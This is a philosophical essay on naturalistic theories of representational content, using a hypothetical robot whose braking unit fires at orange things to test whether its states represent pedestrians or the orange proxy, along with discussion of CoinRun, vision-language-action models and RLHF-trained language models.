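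The problem for the robot is worse than Buckner's dilemma suggests, because the correlation in the original frames was perfect and the content was still undetermined.

### Ideal conditions

Another way to select the right causes is to count only those that operate in good conditions. Dennis Stampe, whose 1977 paper helped start the modern debate, suggested something like this. A tree that fails to grow a ring in a terrible year doesn't refute the idea that rings indicate age, because the rule assumes normal weather. Similarly, a fox may look like a dog from far away in fog, but not from close up in good light. If only the causes that operate in good conditions count, taking the fox for a dog in fog is an error.

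On this account, the braking unit is in error when a stain on the lens makes it fire, because a stained lens is not a good viewing condition. But the unit also fires at a cone three metres away, at noon, through a clean lens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a person who confuses foxes with dogs even in ideal conditions may never have had a representation of dogs, only of some wider group. By the same reasoning, the unit represents orange things, so the account does not count its firing at the cone as an error, as we wanted it to.

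The company could define ideal conditions as those in which only pedestrians wear or carry anything orange. The unit would then count as meaning "pedestrian ahead", but only because someone who already wanted that answer chose the conditions to suit it. Fodor raised an older worry about why a state should keep the content it has in good light when the light is bad. The state might mean "dog" in good light and "dog or fox" in the dark, and the causal facts don't seem to rule this out.

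### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own solution was to compare how a symbol's causes depend on one another. He thought foxes can set off a person's "dog" symbol only because dogs can. If dogs stopped setting it off, foxes would stop too, but dogs could go on setting it off even if foxes stopped. More precisely, a symbol means X if there is a law that Xs cause the symbol, and if every other cause's power to produce it depends on that law but not the other way round.

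We can apply this to the braking unit by breaking the links one at a time:

- Break the link between pedestrians and the unit, for instance by dressing everyone in grey. Cones still set it off.
- Break the link between orange things and the unit. Neither cones nor pedestrians in orange vests set it off any more.

So pedestrians' ability to activate the unit depends on orange things' ability to activate it, and not the reverse. This theory therefore rules out "pedestrian ahead" as the unit's content. If the unit has any content on this theory, "orange thing ahead" is a better candidate, and the unit again makes no error when it responds to the cone.

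The dependence runs the other way only in a historical sense. The unit came to respond to orange only because orange vests went along with pedestrians in training. Fodor excludes historical dependence, with good reason. A bell makes Pavlov's dog salivate only because food once did, yet nobody thinks the dog's saliva means "food". The links have to depend on each other at the same moment, and when the robot meets the cone, the unit's response to orange doesn't depend on pedestrians.

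Fodor's test rules out even "orange thing ahead" as what the unit represents, because orange things affect the unit only through the orange patch they make on the camera's sensor. If we change how orange things look, they stop setting off the unit, but an orange patch on the sensor still does. If we break the link between the patch and the unit, orange things lose their effect too. On this test, the unit therefore represents the patch on the sensor, so it would be correct even when a stain produces the patch.

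Critics have also argued that the theory often assigns states no content at all. Adams and Aizawa pointed out that a well-placed microelectrode could produce almost any brain state, and that its power to do so doesn't depend on dogs or anything else the state is supposed to mean. Such interventions are somewhat unusual in brains but routine in artificial networks, where a researcher can set a unit's activation to any value with a line of code. If they count as causes, then the braking unit has a cause that doesn't depend on orange, and Fodor's condition fails.

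### Better statistics

Roche and Sober describe theories by Marius Usher and Chris Eliasmith that still rely on statistics but use a different measure. On these theories, a state represents whichever candidate raises the state's probability by the largest factor. With the cones included, the unit fires in about 10.2% of frames. It fires in every frame with a pedestrian, every frame with an orange thing and every frame with a cone, so the three candidates tie, each raising its probability by a factor of about 9.8.

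A statistical theory of this kind can leave room for mistakes if the unit is less consistent. Suppose the unit fired at all the pedestrians in training but at only 10 of the 20 cones. It would then fire in 100% of frames with pedestrians, 99% of frames with orange things and 50% of frames with cones. "Pedestrian ahead" would predict the firing better than "orange thing ahead" or "orange cone ahead", so the ten firings at cones would be errors. But something must have set those ten cones apart, such as being taller. "Tall orange thing ahead" would then predict the firing as well as "pedestrian ahead" does, and would predict it better if the unit failed to fire at even one pedestrian in a grey coat.

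Robert Rupert's best test theory has a similar structure: a term refers to the kind of thing that most efficiently causes it. But Rupert applies the theory only to terms for natural kinds, such as species or chemical substances. This rules out "orange thing" and "traffic cone" and gives human beings a good chance of being what the unit represents. That result depends on this restriction, however, and is easily overturned. Once the robot has missed one pedestrian in grey, a crate of oranges that sets off the unit every time would be a more efficient cause than people are, and the unit would mean "oranges".

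Roche and Sober test such theories in general. They call a theory purely probabilistic if it settles a state's content using only the probabilities that connect the state with its possible causes. They examine eight basic versions, two of which are equivalent, and 240 combinations of these. Their tests are lenient, because a theory passes if it picks the right content on even one possible set of probabilities.

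One test is the disjunction problem, and the other is the distality problem, which came up in the sensor example. To pass the second, a theory has to explain why a state represents something in the world instead of a nearer link in the causal chain, such as the image on the retina. Some of the theories pass the first test and some pass the second, but none passes both.

The reasons are fairly simple. Suppose we choose the candidate that is most probable given that the state has occurred. This can favour the distant object over the image, but it always favours "A or B" over "A" if both can accompany the state. Suppose instead that we choose the candidate that makes the state most probable. This can favour "A" over "A or B", but then the nearer cause wins. An orange thing affects the unit only by way of the patch on the sensor, so

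Pr(fires given thing) = Pr(patch given thing) × Pr(fires given patch) + Pr(no patch given thing) × Pr(fires given no patch).

This is a weighted average of the unit's chances of firing with and without the patch. Since the unit is more likely to fire with the patch, the average is lower than Pr(fires given patch) if orange things sometimes fail to produce a patch. Roche and Sober show that theories based on the standard correlation coefficient also fail the distality test, and so does a theory they construct from mutual information.

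A referee of their paper replied that a dog produces a different retinal image almost every time someone sees it, so given that the "dog" state has occurred, "dog" may well be more probable than any particular image. The same is true of the robot, which hardly ever receives exactly the same pixels twice. Roche and Sober answer that a theory built on this idea still fails the disjunction test, and that "dog" may be no more probable than the disjunction of all the images that produce the state. In the robot's case, that disjunction is certain whenever the unit fires in response to the camera.

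They found one purely probabilistic theory that passes both tests. On this theory, a state represents the candidate X for which Pr(X given the state)² − Pr(X)² is largest. They don't recommend it, because they can think of no reason to square the probabilities rather than, for example, cube them. It also fails a slightly stricter version of the disjunction test, in which both A and B make the state more likely. The stricter version is the relevant one for the robot, because cones and pedestrians in vests both make the unit fire.

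Because the tests are so lenient, failing them is strong evidence against the theories that Roche and Sober examined. It doesn't prove that every theory of this kind fails, and Roche and Sober compare the situation to a research programme in biology that nobody should abandon over a few unsolved problems. But in the braking unit's case, the statistics in the original frames were identical for pedestrians and orange things, so no formula that uses only those statistics could distinguish them.

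### What information contributes

In *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, Gualtiero asked readers of a philosophy blog whether the whole attempt to explain content in natural terms had failed. Frances Egan replied that no existing account picks out contents as specific as mental representation requires. Eric Thomson thought this was too pessimistic. He argued that nobody had ever claimed information was enough for content, because that would mean even thermostats think, but that information may still be necessary.

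Thomson's position fits the braking unit fairly well. If the unit fired equally often with and without a parked car ahead, both in training and afterwards, the claim that it represents parked cars would be hard to defend. Information therefore narrows the list of candidates for what the unit represents, and data that separate the proxy from the target narrow it further. This constraint has exceptions, since people can think about unicorns, which have never caused anything. The number of bits also measures only how closely the unit's firing matches each remaining candidate, so it can't settle which one the firing is supposed to match.

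The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the column in a mercury thermometer responds to air pressure as well as temperature, so it carries information about both. Only its function makes it a thermometer and not a pressure gauge. A theorist who appeals to functions has to find one for the braking unit that doesn't simply come from the company's manual.

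## Does training give a controller's states a purpose they can fail at?

A heart's function is to pump blood, even if the heart has stopped. Teleosemantic theories use this feature of functions to explain error. A state whose function is to indicate some condition can occur when the condition doesn't hold, and it then fails at its function. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dretske moved to a view of this kind in the 1980s. He proposed that a state represents what it has the function to indicate, even on occasions when it fails to indicate it.

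These theorists use "purpose" and "failure" as descriptions, not value judgements. The function of a tapeworm's hooks is to grip the host's gut, and a doctor can say so without hoping that they succeed.

A part may also have a function that it rarely fulfils. Sperm are for fertilising eggs, but nearly all of them die without doing so (Papineau 2016, *Teleosemantics*). Papineau also imagines monkeys that give their eagle alarm so readily that most alarms are responses to clouds and aeroplanes. The alarm's function is still to warn of eagles, because it is only beneficial when an eagle is there. By the same reasoning, the delivery robot's braking unit could have the function of indicating pedestrians even if it fired at fifty cones for every pedestrian.

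Functions also help locate a fault. If the lungs stop adding oxygen to the blood, the body goes without oxygen, but the heart has still done its job of pumping blood. Papineau identifies a part's specific function with the most immediate effect it is supposed to have within the larger system. So if the unit fires in response to a pedestrian and the brake jams, the unit hasn't failed. But this assumes that the unit has a function, and no engineer gave it one by hand.

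### Does gradient descent select anything?

On the most common account, called etiological, a part's function depends on its history. In the philosopher Karen Neander's version, a part's function is roughly whatever earlier parts of its type did that helped an organism's ancestors reproduce and led natural selection to favour the genes behind it. The heart's function is to pump blood, rather than to make a thumping noise, because hearts spread as a result of pumping.

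Engineers usually train networks by gradient descent, which works differently. Suppose, to simplify, that the strength of the robot's braking signal is w × o, where o is 1 if the image contains an orange patch and 0 if it doesn't. The label y is 1 for frames in which the robot should brake and 0 for the rest. If the error on a frame is (y − w × o)², gradient descent changes the weight w by a small step that reduces the error:

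new w = w + 2η × o × (y − w × o),

where η sets the size of the step. With w at 0.2 and η at 0.1, a frame with a pedestrian in an orange vest raises w to 0.36. A frame without any orange leaves w as it was. A frame with an orange cone and no pedestrian would then lower w from 0.36 to 0.288, but the company's original data contained no such frames, so w rises towards 1.

Nothing reproduced during training, and no rival weights competed. The unit therefore has no function under a theory that requires natural selection. Selection might instead come from engineers, who discard many designs. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) suggest in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that AI systems arguably undergo selection at least as much as other artefacts do. If the company trained ten controllers and shipped the best one, it selected among variants. But if all ten had a unit that responded to orange, that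 selection doesn't explain why the shipped controller has one.

Justin Garson proposes a looser notion of selection, which requires only that a process keep some things and lose others, even if none of them makes copies. His example is the brain, where some connections between neurons survive and others disappear. Some network training fits this description well, as when engineers prune a network by deleting connections that contribute little. Ordinary gradient descent fits less well, because it changed the weight of 0.2 instead of keeping or discarding it. We could still say that the network began with many random units and that training kept the orange-sensitive one in control of the brake while others lost their influence. Whether training retained that unit or remodelled it seems to depend on how finely we describe the process.

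Accounts based on learning avoid this difficulty because they don't require variants. Dretske held that a state can acquire a function when conditioning recruits it to control behaviour. Shea also allows functions to come from learning, provided that feedback from success and failure stabilises what the system does. The formula above describes a process of this kind. The link between orange and braking grew stronger because braking in response to orange matched the labels, and the link would have weakened if such braking had often failed to match them. On these accounts the unit probably has a function, but it is harder to say whether that function is to indicate pedestrians or orange things.

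During training, the company showed the robot stored frames and compared its outputs with labels that people had written, so the robot never braked for anyone. The CoinRun agent is a clearer case, because its own actions in the game earned the reward. Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss a similar agent that explores a virtual room, is told that an unfamiliar object is "a dax", and later earns a reward for picking up the dax on request. They think there is little doubt that its training gave it functions that concern the objects in that virtual world. For the robot, the labels have to take the place of consequences, which they can do if the people who wrote them were trying to mark the frames that really showed a pedestrian.

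The learning account may also cover too much. In a blog post on the published version of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière write that what matters is whether training selected a system's states for carrying information that guides successful behaviour. A reader, Wojciech Kryszak, objected that this would also cover a PID controller, the standard device for holding an oven or a motor at a set value, since engineers tune its few settings until it works well. Defenders could accept that a tuned oven has states with functions, since Coelho Mollo and Millière say that content doesn't require a mind, understanding or consciousness. But anyone who thinks an oven represents nothing will want to add a further requirement, such as Buckner's, which concerns what a system can learn from its own errors.

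### What the company wanted the controller for

A laptop's trackpad is for moving the cursor because its designers and users intend it for that. It is hard to explain the braking unit's function this way, because the company's engineers had no intentions about the unit and may not know it exists. They specified the network's general layout, supplied the frames and started the training. *Do opaque algorithms have functions?* (Hurshman, 2024) argues more generally that the parts of an opaque network don't get functions from engineers' intentions, because the engineers lack the necessary beliefs about how those parts work.

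This summary of Hurshman comes from *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference abstract. (Metasemantics is the study of what gives a state its content.) The abstract accepts the premise about engineers' ignorance but rejects the conclusion. It argues that a whole system has a "deployment function" if people design, deploy or use it for something. A part of the system then has a function if it contributes to that purpose by doing some particular thing, whether or not anyone knows that it does.

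The abstract's example is Roman concrete, which is unusually durable in seawater, partly because minerals in it form tiny plates that resist cracking. The Romans could not have known about the plates, but they wanted concrete that survived in the sea. If contributing to that goal makes forming plates the minerals' function, the braking unit can have a function in the same way. The company uses the controller to avoid hitting people, and the unit contributes by signalling when to brake.

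A unit's deployment function depends on what the unit actually contributes, so a label in the company's manual wouldn't be enough to determine the unit's content. The company could call any unit a "pedestrian detector" in the manual, even one that only dims the headlights.

The deployment account also differs from the systemic theory of functions, which says that a part's function is its contribution to some activity of the whole that we want to analyse. That theory has trouble with malfunction, because a part that stops contributing simply has a different causal role. Some of its defenders reply that a part malfunctions when it behaves in a statistically unusual way, but firing at something orange is usual for the braking unit. On the deployment account, people rely on the system to do something in particular, which sets a standard the unit can fail to meet.

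Daniel Dennett's vending machine example illustrates how much can depend on use. An American drinks machine enters an internal state, Q, when someone inserts a US quarter. It also enters Q when someone inserts a metal slug of the right weight and size, which is a mistake. Now suppose that a drinks company in Panama chooses the same machine because it accepts quarter-balboas. Quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984 look different from US quarters, but American mints made them from the same stock, so a standard machine can't tell the two coins apart.

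| Coin that puts the machine into state Q | In use in the United States | In use in Panama |
|---|---|---|
| US quarter | Correct | Error |
| Quarter-balboa | Error | Correct |
| Metal slug | Error | Error |

The move changes nothing inside the machine, but accepting a quarter-balboa is now correct and accepting a quarter is now a mistake. Dennett adds that this holds only if the machine was chosen for its new job. If someone had shipped it to Panama by accident, its first response to a quarter-balboa would have meant nothing, although its new owners might soon have noticed that it was useful and put it to work.

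Similarly, suppose a warehouse buys the robot's controller and uses it, unaltered, to stop trolleys at the orange cones that mark spills. On the deployment account, the unit's firing at a cone is now correct, although the same firing was an error on the street if the unit's function there was to indicate pedestrians. On a training-based account, the unit keeps whatever function it had on the street.

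According to the conference abstract, the deployment account fits researchers' aims in studying the insides of networks. They want to predict failures and build systems that do the jobs people now need, and what training stabilised matters less for those aims. That seems right about the standard of success. But the training history is still relevant, because if the warehouse's controller one day stops for a worker in an orange vest, the explanation will involve the old training frames.

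The account also has trouble with a street where every pedestrian wears grey, because the unit never helps the robot avoid anyone there. If the unit's function is whatever it contributes, it has no function to fail at on that street, even though this is where the company would most like to say that it is failing. The abstract refers to a part's "characteristic" contribution, which could include what the unit contributes on other streets. But then someone has to decide how many streets to count, and that decision could change the unit's function.

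A more basic objection is that this kind of content is second-hand. Fodor dismissed Dennett's vending machine example as irrelevant because artefacts have only the meaning that people give them. Dennett thinks human minds are in the same position, since natural selection gave their states their functions. The intentions of designers or users can't explain how meaning arises in the first place, because those intentions already have content. We can still use them to judge whether the robot's state is in error, as long as we accept that the standard comes from outside the robot.

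### Later training, frozen copies and lucky networks

Developers often train a controller in stages. Suppose the company first trains the robot to brake and then trains it to stay on the pavement, using frames with no people and nothing orange in them. In the simple formula above, the second stage never changes w, because o is always 0. The link between orange and braking remains, even though nothing in the recent training supported it.

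Biologists face the same question about an emu's wings. Its ancestors' forelimbs evolved for flight, but the wings no longer have that function, so some etiological theorists hold that only recent selection counts. On that view, the braking unit might have lost its function during the second stage, as the wings did. But the emu no longer flies, whereas the robot still brakes when the unit fires. It seems more natural to say that the unit kept the function it gained in the first stage. In Brown and Young's experiments, features of an agent's first goal still affected its choices after training on a second, which also suggests that states from an earlier stage can remain in use. If a later stage had rewarded the robot for stopping at cones, the unit could have acquired a new function, though it would be hard to say at which training step this happened.

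Copying is easier to deal with. The company might train one controller and install its frozen weights, which no longer change, on 5,000 robots. None of these copies has ever received feedback, but a theorist can still say that their states have functions, because the original's training shaped their weights. Etiological theories treat a newborn's heart the same way. It has never helped anyone to survive, but it has a function because of what earlier hearts did.

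The case is different if engineers put a frozen network into a new system and only the system around it learns. Coelho Mollo and Millière's example is SayCan, in which a language model breaks a request such as "bring me an apple" into steps for a robot to carry out. The robot's successes and failures never adjust the language model, so the robot's movements among real apples don't give the model's states any new functions. On the deployment account, the model could still acquire one, because people use the whole system to fetch things and the model helps it do so.

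Historical theories have the most difficulty with states that have no relevant history. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and accidentally producing an exact physical duplicate of a man. On a strict etiological theory, this "Swampman" has no thoughts about anything, because his brain states were never selected for a job. Landau and Keren describe Shea's reply that Swampman has no settled content at first but can acquire it as he interacts with the world and feedback stabilises his behaviour.

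Networks start training with random weights, so the equivalent of Swampman would be a network whose random weights happened to make it brake at everything orange. This is extremely unlikely for a large network, but it raises a problem for Shea's reply that Swampman does not. If w is already 1, then y − w × o is 0 on all the company's frames, and training changes nothing. It is then unclear whether the feedback has stabilised the network or had no effect.

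Evolutionary theorists have a partial answer. Even after every member of a species has a trait, selection can continue by removing harmful mutations as they arise. Similarly, if w slipped to 0.9, the next frame with a pedestrian in a vest would raise it to 0.92, so training would protect the lucky value even though it hadn't produced it. But if w never slips, training has nothing to correct. For such cases in biology, one proposal is that a trait keeps its function while it remains useful. That proposal applies only to traits that selection once favoured, though, and training never favoured the lucky weight.

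A smaller amount of luck is probably normal and causes no difficulty. For example, one of the network's random units may respond weakly to orange before training, and training may then connect it firmly to the brake. This resembles what Dretske described, because the unit already indicated something and learning recruited it for that reason.

The table compares the two most promising sources of functions for these controllers' parts. Two other candidates, natural selection and engineers' intentions about the parts themselves, would give the parts no functions if Hurshman is right.

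| Controller | Do its states get functions from training? | Do they get functions from use? |
|---|---|---|
| Braking controller after training | Yes, if stabilisation by learning is enough | Yes, because the company designed it to avoid people |
| Frozen copy on a new robot | Yes, from the original's training | Yes |
| The same controller, sold to a warehouse | They keep the old ones | They get new ones |
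| Frozen language model in a robot | Only from its earlier training | Yes, if it contributes to the robot's task |
| Lucky random network that nobody uses | No | No |
| Lucky random network on a working robot | Not until feedback stabilises it | Yes |

### Functions from text

Controllers built on language models raise a further difficulty: much of their training consists of predicting text, so a state might have a function that concerns only words. Mallory's *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings* examines a simple case in detail, an algorithm that assigns each word a list of numbers, called an embedding. Mallory's example in an earlier talk was Word2Vec, one of the first widely used methods of this kind. It learns from which words appear near each other, so words used in similar contexts get similar numbers.

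Mallory starts from the part of the system that uses an embedding and concludes that embeddings are "pushmi-pullyu" representations, the philosopher Ruth Millikan's term for representations that describe how things are and direct what to do at the same time. According to Mallory, an embedding describes the contexts in which a word appears. So the embedding for "coffee" would be wrong if it misplaced the word among other words, regardless of the temperature or taste of actual coffee. Mallory also argues that changing one embedding into another corresponds to a change in what they represent, much as moving a pin on a map changes the place it stands for.

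Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that predicting the next word gives a language model a function that concerns only language. They call this its proximate function and argue that some models also have an "ultimate" function, which they fulfil by predicting words but which depends on how the world is. For a state to represent something in the world, they require that it carry information about that thing, perhaps indirectly, and that training selected the state because it carries that information. The first requirement is fairly easy to meet, because people who live in the world wrote the text. The model gets this information indirectly, but people can also think about things they have never been near, such as enriched uranium.

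Coelho Mollo and Millière's strongest case for the second requirement is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers collect several answers to each prompt, and people rank them by standards that include honesty, helpfulness and truth. A second model learns to predict these rankings, and the developers then train the language model to give answers with high predicted rankings. The two argue that rewarding truth in this way gives the language model the function of producing true statements. On their view, when it says something false, it fails at that function and so misrepresents the world.

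The argument depends on how reliably people rank true answers above false ones, and they may reward answers that merely look correct. The training does give the model a standard it can fail to meet, but that standard might be truth, what people find convincing, or what the second model predicts they will prefer.

Coelho Mollo and Millière are more cautious about models without this training. Othello-GPT learned only from written records of moves in the board game Othello, but researchers found that it tracks the state of the board, which helps it predict legal moves. Predicting this text well seems to require tracking something other than text, so training could have favoured states that do so. Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument about examples in a prompt is weaker. They suggest that when a user shows a model a few colour names with matching colour codes and asks for the next code, the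 model temporarily gains the function of matching names to colours. The model often gets the code right, but its weights don't change and nothing it learns this way lasts beyond the session, so the stabilisation would be very brief.

They also deny that cameras or bodies are enough. CLIP, a model that learned to match images with their captions, doesn't qualify in their view, because they see nothing in its training that could give it a function concerning the world itself. The braking controller also learned from stored images with text attached, so the same objection may apply to it. One possible difference is that the company's labellers had the job of marking every frame correctly, whereas CLIP's training only rewarded it for matching images and captions that were already paired. That is a small difference for a theory to depend on. Not everyone accepts the overall argument, either. Cojocariu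 (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that the question is how representations connect with the world, but maintains that the problem remains unsolved.

The robot controllers in the cue-conflict tests are better candidates than CLIP. In their blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière single out vision-language-action models, including the series that π0 belongs to, because training combines what these models see with what they do. They say that at least some of the models' internal states persist because they help the system choose actions that change the world in the right way. That gives π0's states a purpose they can fail at. But in the experiments where π0 followed the camera angle and ignored the instruction, its training had rewarded actions that suited both, so we can't yet tell from its states' contribution to that success which of the two they were supposed to track.

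## Does the state represent the proxy or the target?

Philosophers have long argued over the same question about frogs. A frog snaps at anything small, dark and moving, which near a pond is often a fly it can eat. The signal in the frog's visual system that triggers the snap could mean "fly", "food" or "small dark moving thing". If the frog snaps at a black pellet rolled past it, the signal is false on the first two readings and true on the third.

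Jerry Fodor argued that we can't choose between these readings by appealing to the signal's function. Suppose that, around this frog, all flies are small, dark and moving, and nothing else is. Snapping at flies then helped past frogs exactly as much as snapping at small dark moving things. We can describe the signal's function either way, and if its content depends on which description we choose, the content comes from us. No real pond is like this, but in the delivery company's original training frames, the proxy and the target always occurred together.

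The difficulty remains even if the proxy sometimes occurs without the target, because both contributed to the system's success. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the frog's detector spread because it responded to small dark moving things and because those things nourished the frogs that caught them. Similarly, the braking unit responded to orange, the robot's output was "brake", and braking was right because a pedestrian was there. Theorists can agree on these facts and still disagree about which of them determines what the state represents.

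### Millikan: what the response needs

Ruth Millikan treats every representation as a message from a producer, the part of a system that generates it, to a consumer, the part that acts on it. In the frog, the visual system is the producer and the mechanism that moves the tongue is the consumer. On her theory, the message means whatever it had to correspond to on the past occasions when the consumer did its job in the way that helped such mechanisms to spread. The tongue mechanism's job is to get food, and it succeeded when food was there. The signal therefore means roughly "frog food here, now", even though frogs can't see whether something is nutritious.

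The same reasoning applies to signals between animals. Beavers slap the water with their tails to make other beavers dive for cover. Diving helps only if there is danger, so the splash means danger at that place and time.

Papineau has a general recipe for contents of this kind. If a consumer responds to a state R with behaviour B, and its purpose is some end E, then R represents the condition C that ensures that B brings about E. In the robot, R is the unit's firing, B is braking and E is not hitting anyone. Braking prevents a collision with a person only when there is a person to hit, so C is "pedestrian ahead", and the unit's firing at the cone is false. If the cone happens to mark a trench, the robot is lucky to have braked, but the firing is still false. Papineau gives the similar case of a thirsty monkey that sets off for a stream, not knowing it has dried up, and finds a pool on the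 way. The monkey gets water, but its belief about the stream was false.

One objection is that a frog also needs oxygen and gravity to benefit from a meal, but nobody thinks the signal means "food, and the air is breathable". Millikan's interpreters reply that a condition is part of the content only if it occurs specifically with the signal, and oxygen is present whether or not the signal occurs. The same reply excludes the dry weather, which was a problem for Dretske's early theory. The weather was dry in all 10,000 frames, including the 9,000 in which the unit was silent. The orange vests did occur specifically with the firing, but they aren't part of the content either, because braking would have been just as useful if the pedestrians had worn grey.

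Other conditions are harder to remove. A fly does a frog no good if it is infected or if a crow is standing beside it. Karen Neander objected that Millikan's theory therefore makes the signal mean something like "uninfected food with no crow nearby". Millikan replies that the frog's visual system receives no such detailed information, so it can't have the function of signalling it. This reply makes the content depend partly on what the producer can detect, so a critic may ask why it doesn't matter that the braking unit can't detect pedestrians as such. Millikan could answer that an orange patch did carry information about pedestrians in the training frames, whereas the frog never received any information about infections.

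### Neander: what the producer responds to

On Neander's producer-based theory, a perceptual state represents whatever the perceptual system has the function of responding to by producing that state, where responding to something means being caused by it to produce the state. Past frogs' visual pathways responded to small, dark, moving things, and natural selection favoured those pathways because such things were often food. Selection can't have favoured a visual sensitivity to nutritional value, because no frog ever had one. The signal therefore means "small dark moving thing", which is true of the pellet.

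Training, too, can strengthen only the responses a network makes. If the company had replaced a pedestrian with a shop dummy in the same vest, the unit would have fired the same way, so it had no sensitivity to people for training to strengthen. On Neander's theory, the unit represents orange things, so it represents the cone correctly when it fires at it.

The theory does allow for some misrepresentation. A frog with damage to its thalamus, a region deep in the brain, will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own limbs, so its signal occurs when nothing small and dark is in front of it. Similarly, the braking unit misrepresents the street when a stain on the lens makes it fire. These errors occur when something interferes with the normal response. Nothing interferes when the unit responds to the cone, so that response is not an error of this kind.

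Neander defends these modest contents by appealing to vision science. In standard theories, the visual system first represents the surface features of objects, then the deeper properties that matter for survival. Her theory fits that order, whereas Millikan's sometimes implies that perception represents only the deeper properties.

The philosopher Paul Pietroski illustrates the disagreement with imaginary creatures called kimu. Kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things cause. These kimu enjoy the state, so they climb hills to see something red. Their predators, the snorf, hunt only in the valleys, so the climbers survive and the mutation spreads. On Millikan's theory, the state means something like "no snorf this way", even though living kimu may never have seen a snorf and might not recognise one. Pietroski finds this implausible. He suggests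 what amounts to a cue-conflict test, in which someone plants a red flag among a crowd of snorf and the kimu eagerly join them.

On Neander's theory the state means "red", as Pietroski wants. Millikan accepts the result he objects to, and argues that we should distinguish what a state represents from what causes it. Otherwise, she argues, a tortoise could not think that there is food in some direction, because nutritional value is invisible. Shea gives intuitions about the kimu little weight, partly because they probably come from imagining that the kimu consciously see red. This seems right for the robot too, since we need not suppose that the braking unit sees orange. But some people sympathetic to Millikan share the underlying worry. *Teleosemantics and Animal Communication*, which takes much of its account from her theory, concludes that the theory alone does not give adequate results.

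### Shea and Dretske: what explains the success

Shea starts from a "task function", an outcome that a system produces in response to a range of inputs and that evolution, learning or the system's own survival has stabilised. He then asks which correlations between internal states and the world explain how the system achieves that outcome. A correlation fixes content if it explains this without relying on a further correlation, and Shea calls the information it carries "unmediated explanatory information".

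For example, the frog's signal correlates with little black things, but this explains how frogs came to be fed only if we add that little black things tend to be nutritious flying objects. The signal's correlation with nutritious flying objects explains this without the extra assumption. So the signal represents flies, even though the frog can't tell flies from other little black things. Shea admits that his theory doesn't decide between "fly" and "flying nutritious object", and suggests "something flyish" as a loose description.

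With 20 cone frames added to the training set, the braking unit carried slightly more information about orange things than about pedestrians. On a purely statistical theory, that would count in favour of "orange thing ahead" as the unit's content. On Shea's theory, a weaker correlation can fix the content if it explains why the behaviour succeeds. We can explain the robot's successful braking by saying that the unit fired when a pedestrian was ahead. If we say instead that it fired when something orange was ahead, we have to add that the orange things were on pedestrians. "Pedestrian ahead" is therefore the better candidate.

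Dretske's account of learning leads to a similar result, though less firmly. Suppose a state in an animal's brain already correlates with whether a peanut is on the left or the right, and the animal learns to reach to the matching side. Learning has recruited that state to control the reaching because it indicated where the peanut was. Shea sees this as one case of his more general theory, in which the correlation need not exist before learning begins, because in an artificial network it can develop together with the behaviour it guides.

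But Dretske saw a problem with systems that have only one way to detect something. The magnets in the ocean bacteria indicate the local magnetic field whenever they indicate water low in oxygen. Adding a light sensor wouldn't help, because the state could then indicate "magnetic north or dim light" rather than low oxygen. In 1986 he therefore proposed that a creature represents the more distant condition only if it can learn any number of new routes to it, so that no fixed list of nearer cues covers them all. He later seems to have dropped this as a general requirement. The braking controller doesn't meet it, because the unit detects pedestrians only through orange and the company has frozen the weights.

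### The verdicts on the robot

| Theory | Content of the firing | Firing at the cone | Silence at the pedestrian in grey, if silence has content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millikan | "pedestrian ahead" | False | False: "no pedestrian ahead" |
| Neander | "orange thing ahead" | True | True: "nothing orange ahead" |
| Shea | "pedestrian ahead" | False | False: "no pedestrian ahead" |
| Dretske, going by why learning recruited the unit | "pedestrian ahead" | False | False: "no pedestrian ahead" |
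| Dretske, requiring many routes | Nothing definite | No verdict | No verdict |

Whether the unit's silence represents anything depends on how the rest of the controller uses it. In one design, the motor drives the robot forward by default and the unit's firing interrupts it. The controller then makes no use of the silence, just as a beaver that doesn't splash sends no message. In another design, a later part of the network uses the unit's value on every frame to set the speed. Zero is then an input like any other, and it makes the robot keep driving.

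Shea's rule of thumb is that if a stage of processing can be in several incompatible states, each with a different effect on what happens next, it usually makes sense to give each state a different content. This supports giving the silence a content in the second design. Training probably shaped the response to silence too, because a network that braked on the 9,000 frames without pedestrians would have scored badly. So on the theories that favour the target, when the robot in the second design overlooks the pedestrian in grey, it is also in a state that falsely represents the path as clear of pedestrians.

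The target can be described in several ways, which the table doesn't show. In the original frames, every pedestrian was also a person, a living thing and an obstacle, and braking was useful partly because there was an obstacle. If the unit means "obstacle ahead", then it represents the cone correctly, even on Millikan's theory. Artiga makes this point about dragonflies in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*. Dragonflies have neurons that fire only when a small moving target crosses the right part of their view, and these neurons then steer them to their prey. The dragonfly succeeds partly because the prey is nutritious, but also because it is small and isn't poisonous. According to Artiga, Millikan's theory provides no way to pick one of these.

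Nicholas Agar proposes including every property that contributed to the signal's success, so that the frog's signal means "small dark moving frog food". Applied to the robot, this gives "orange pedestrian ahead". The firing at the cone is then false, but the silence at the pedestrian in grey is, oddly, true, because no orange pedestrian was there. Artiga objects more generally that such combined contents are far from anything scientists or ordinary people would accept. Others, including Shea with "flyish", think we should accept some vagueness in simple systems. But if the content is vague between "pedestrian" and "obstacle", it is unclear whether the robot was wrong about the cone.

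### When the reward comes from the target

The target has a clearer role in reinforcement learning than it does for organisms in a pond, because somebody wrote it into the code. In CoinRun, only the coin earned a reward. Suppose one of the network's units fires when the end wall comes into view and makes the agent run towards the wall.

Training strengthened the link between this unit and running because running led to reward, and the reward came from the coin. If the designers had removed every coin and kept the walls, the agent would have received no reward and the link would not have formed. Shea discusses an animal that learns to choose the larger of two collections of objects. He is confident that the animal's internal state represents number, partly because the experimenter decided what to reward. CoinRun's designers made the same kind of decision, so by this reasoning the unit means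 "coin ahead" and is false once the coin has moved.

But no training episode ever favoured the coin over the wall. A second training run could be identical to the first, except that the program gives the reward for reaching the spot beside the wall where the coin sits. If both runs used the same random numbers, every picture, action and reward would be the same, and so would the final weights. On Millikan's and Shea's theories, two identical networks could then have units with different contents, one about coins and the other about a place beside a wall. This doesn't refute the theories, since both theorists already accept that content depends on history, but it does show that the content "coin ahead" rests here only on a line of code that made no difference to the network.

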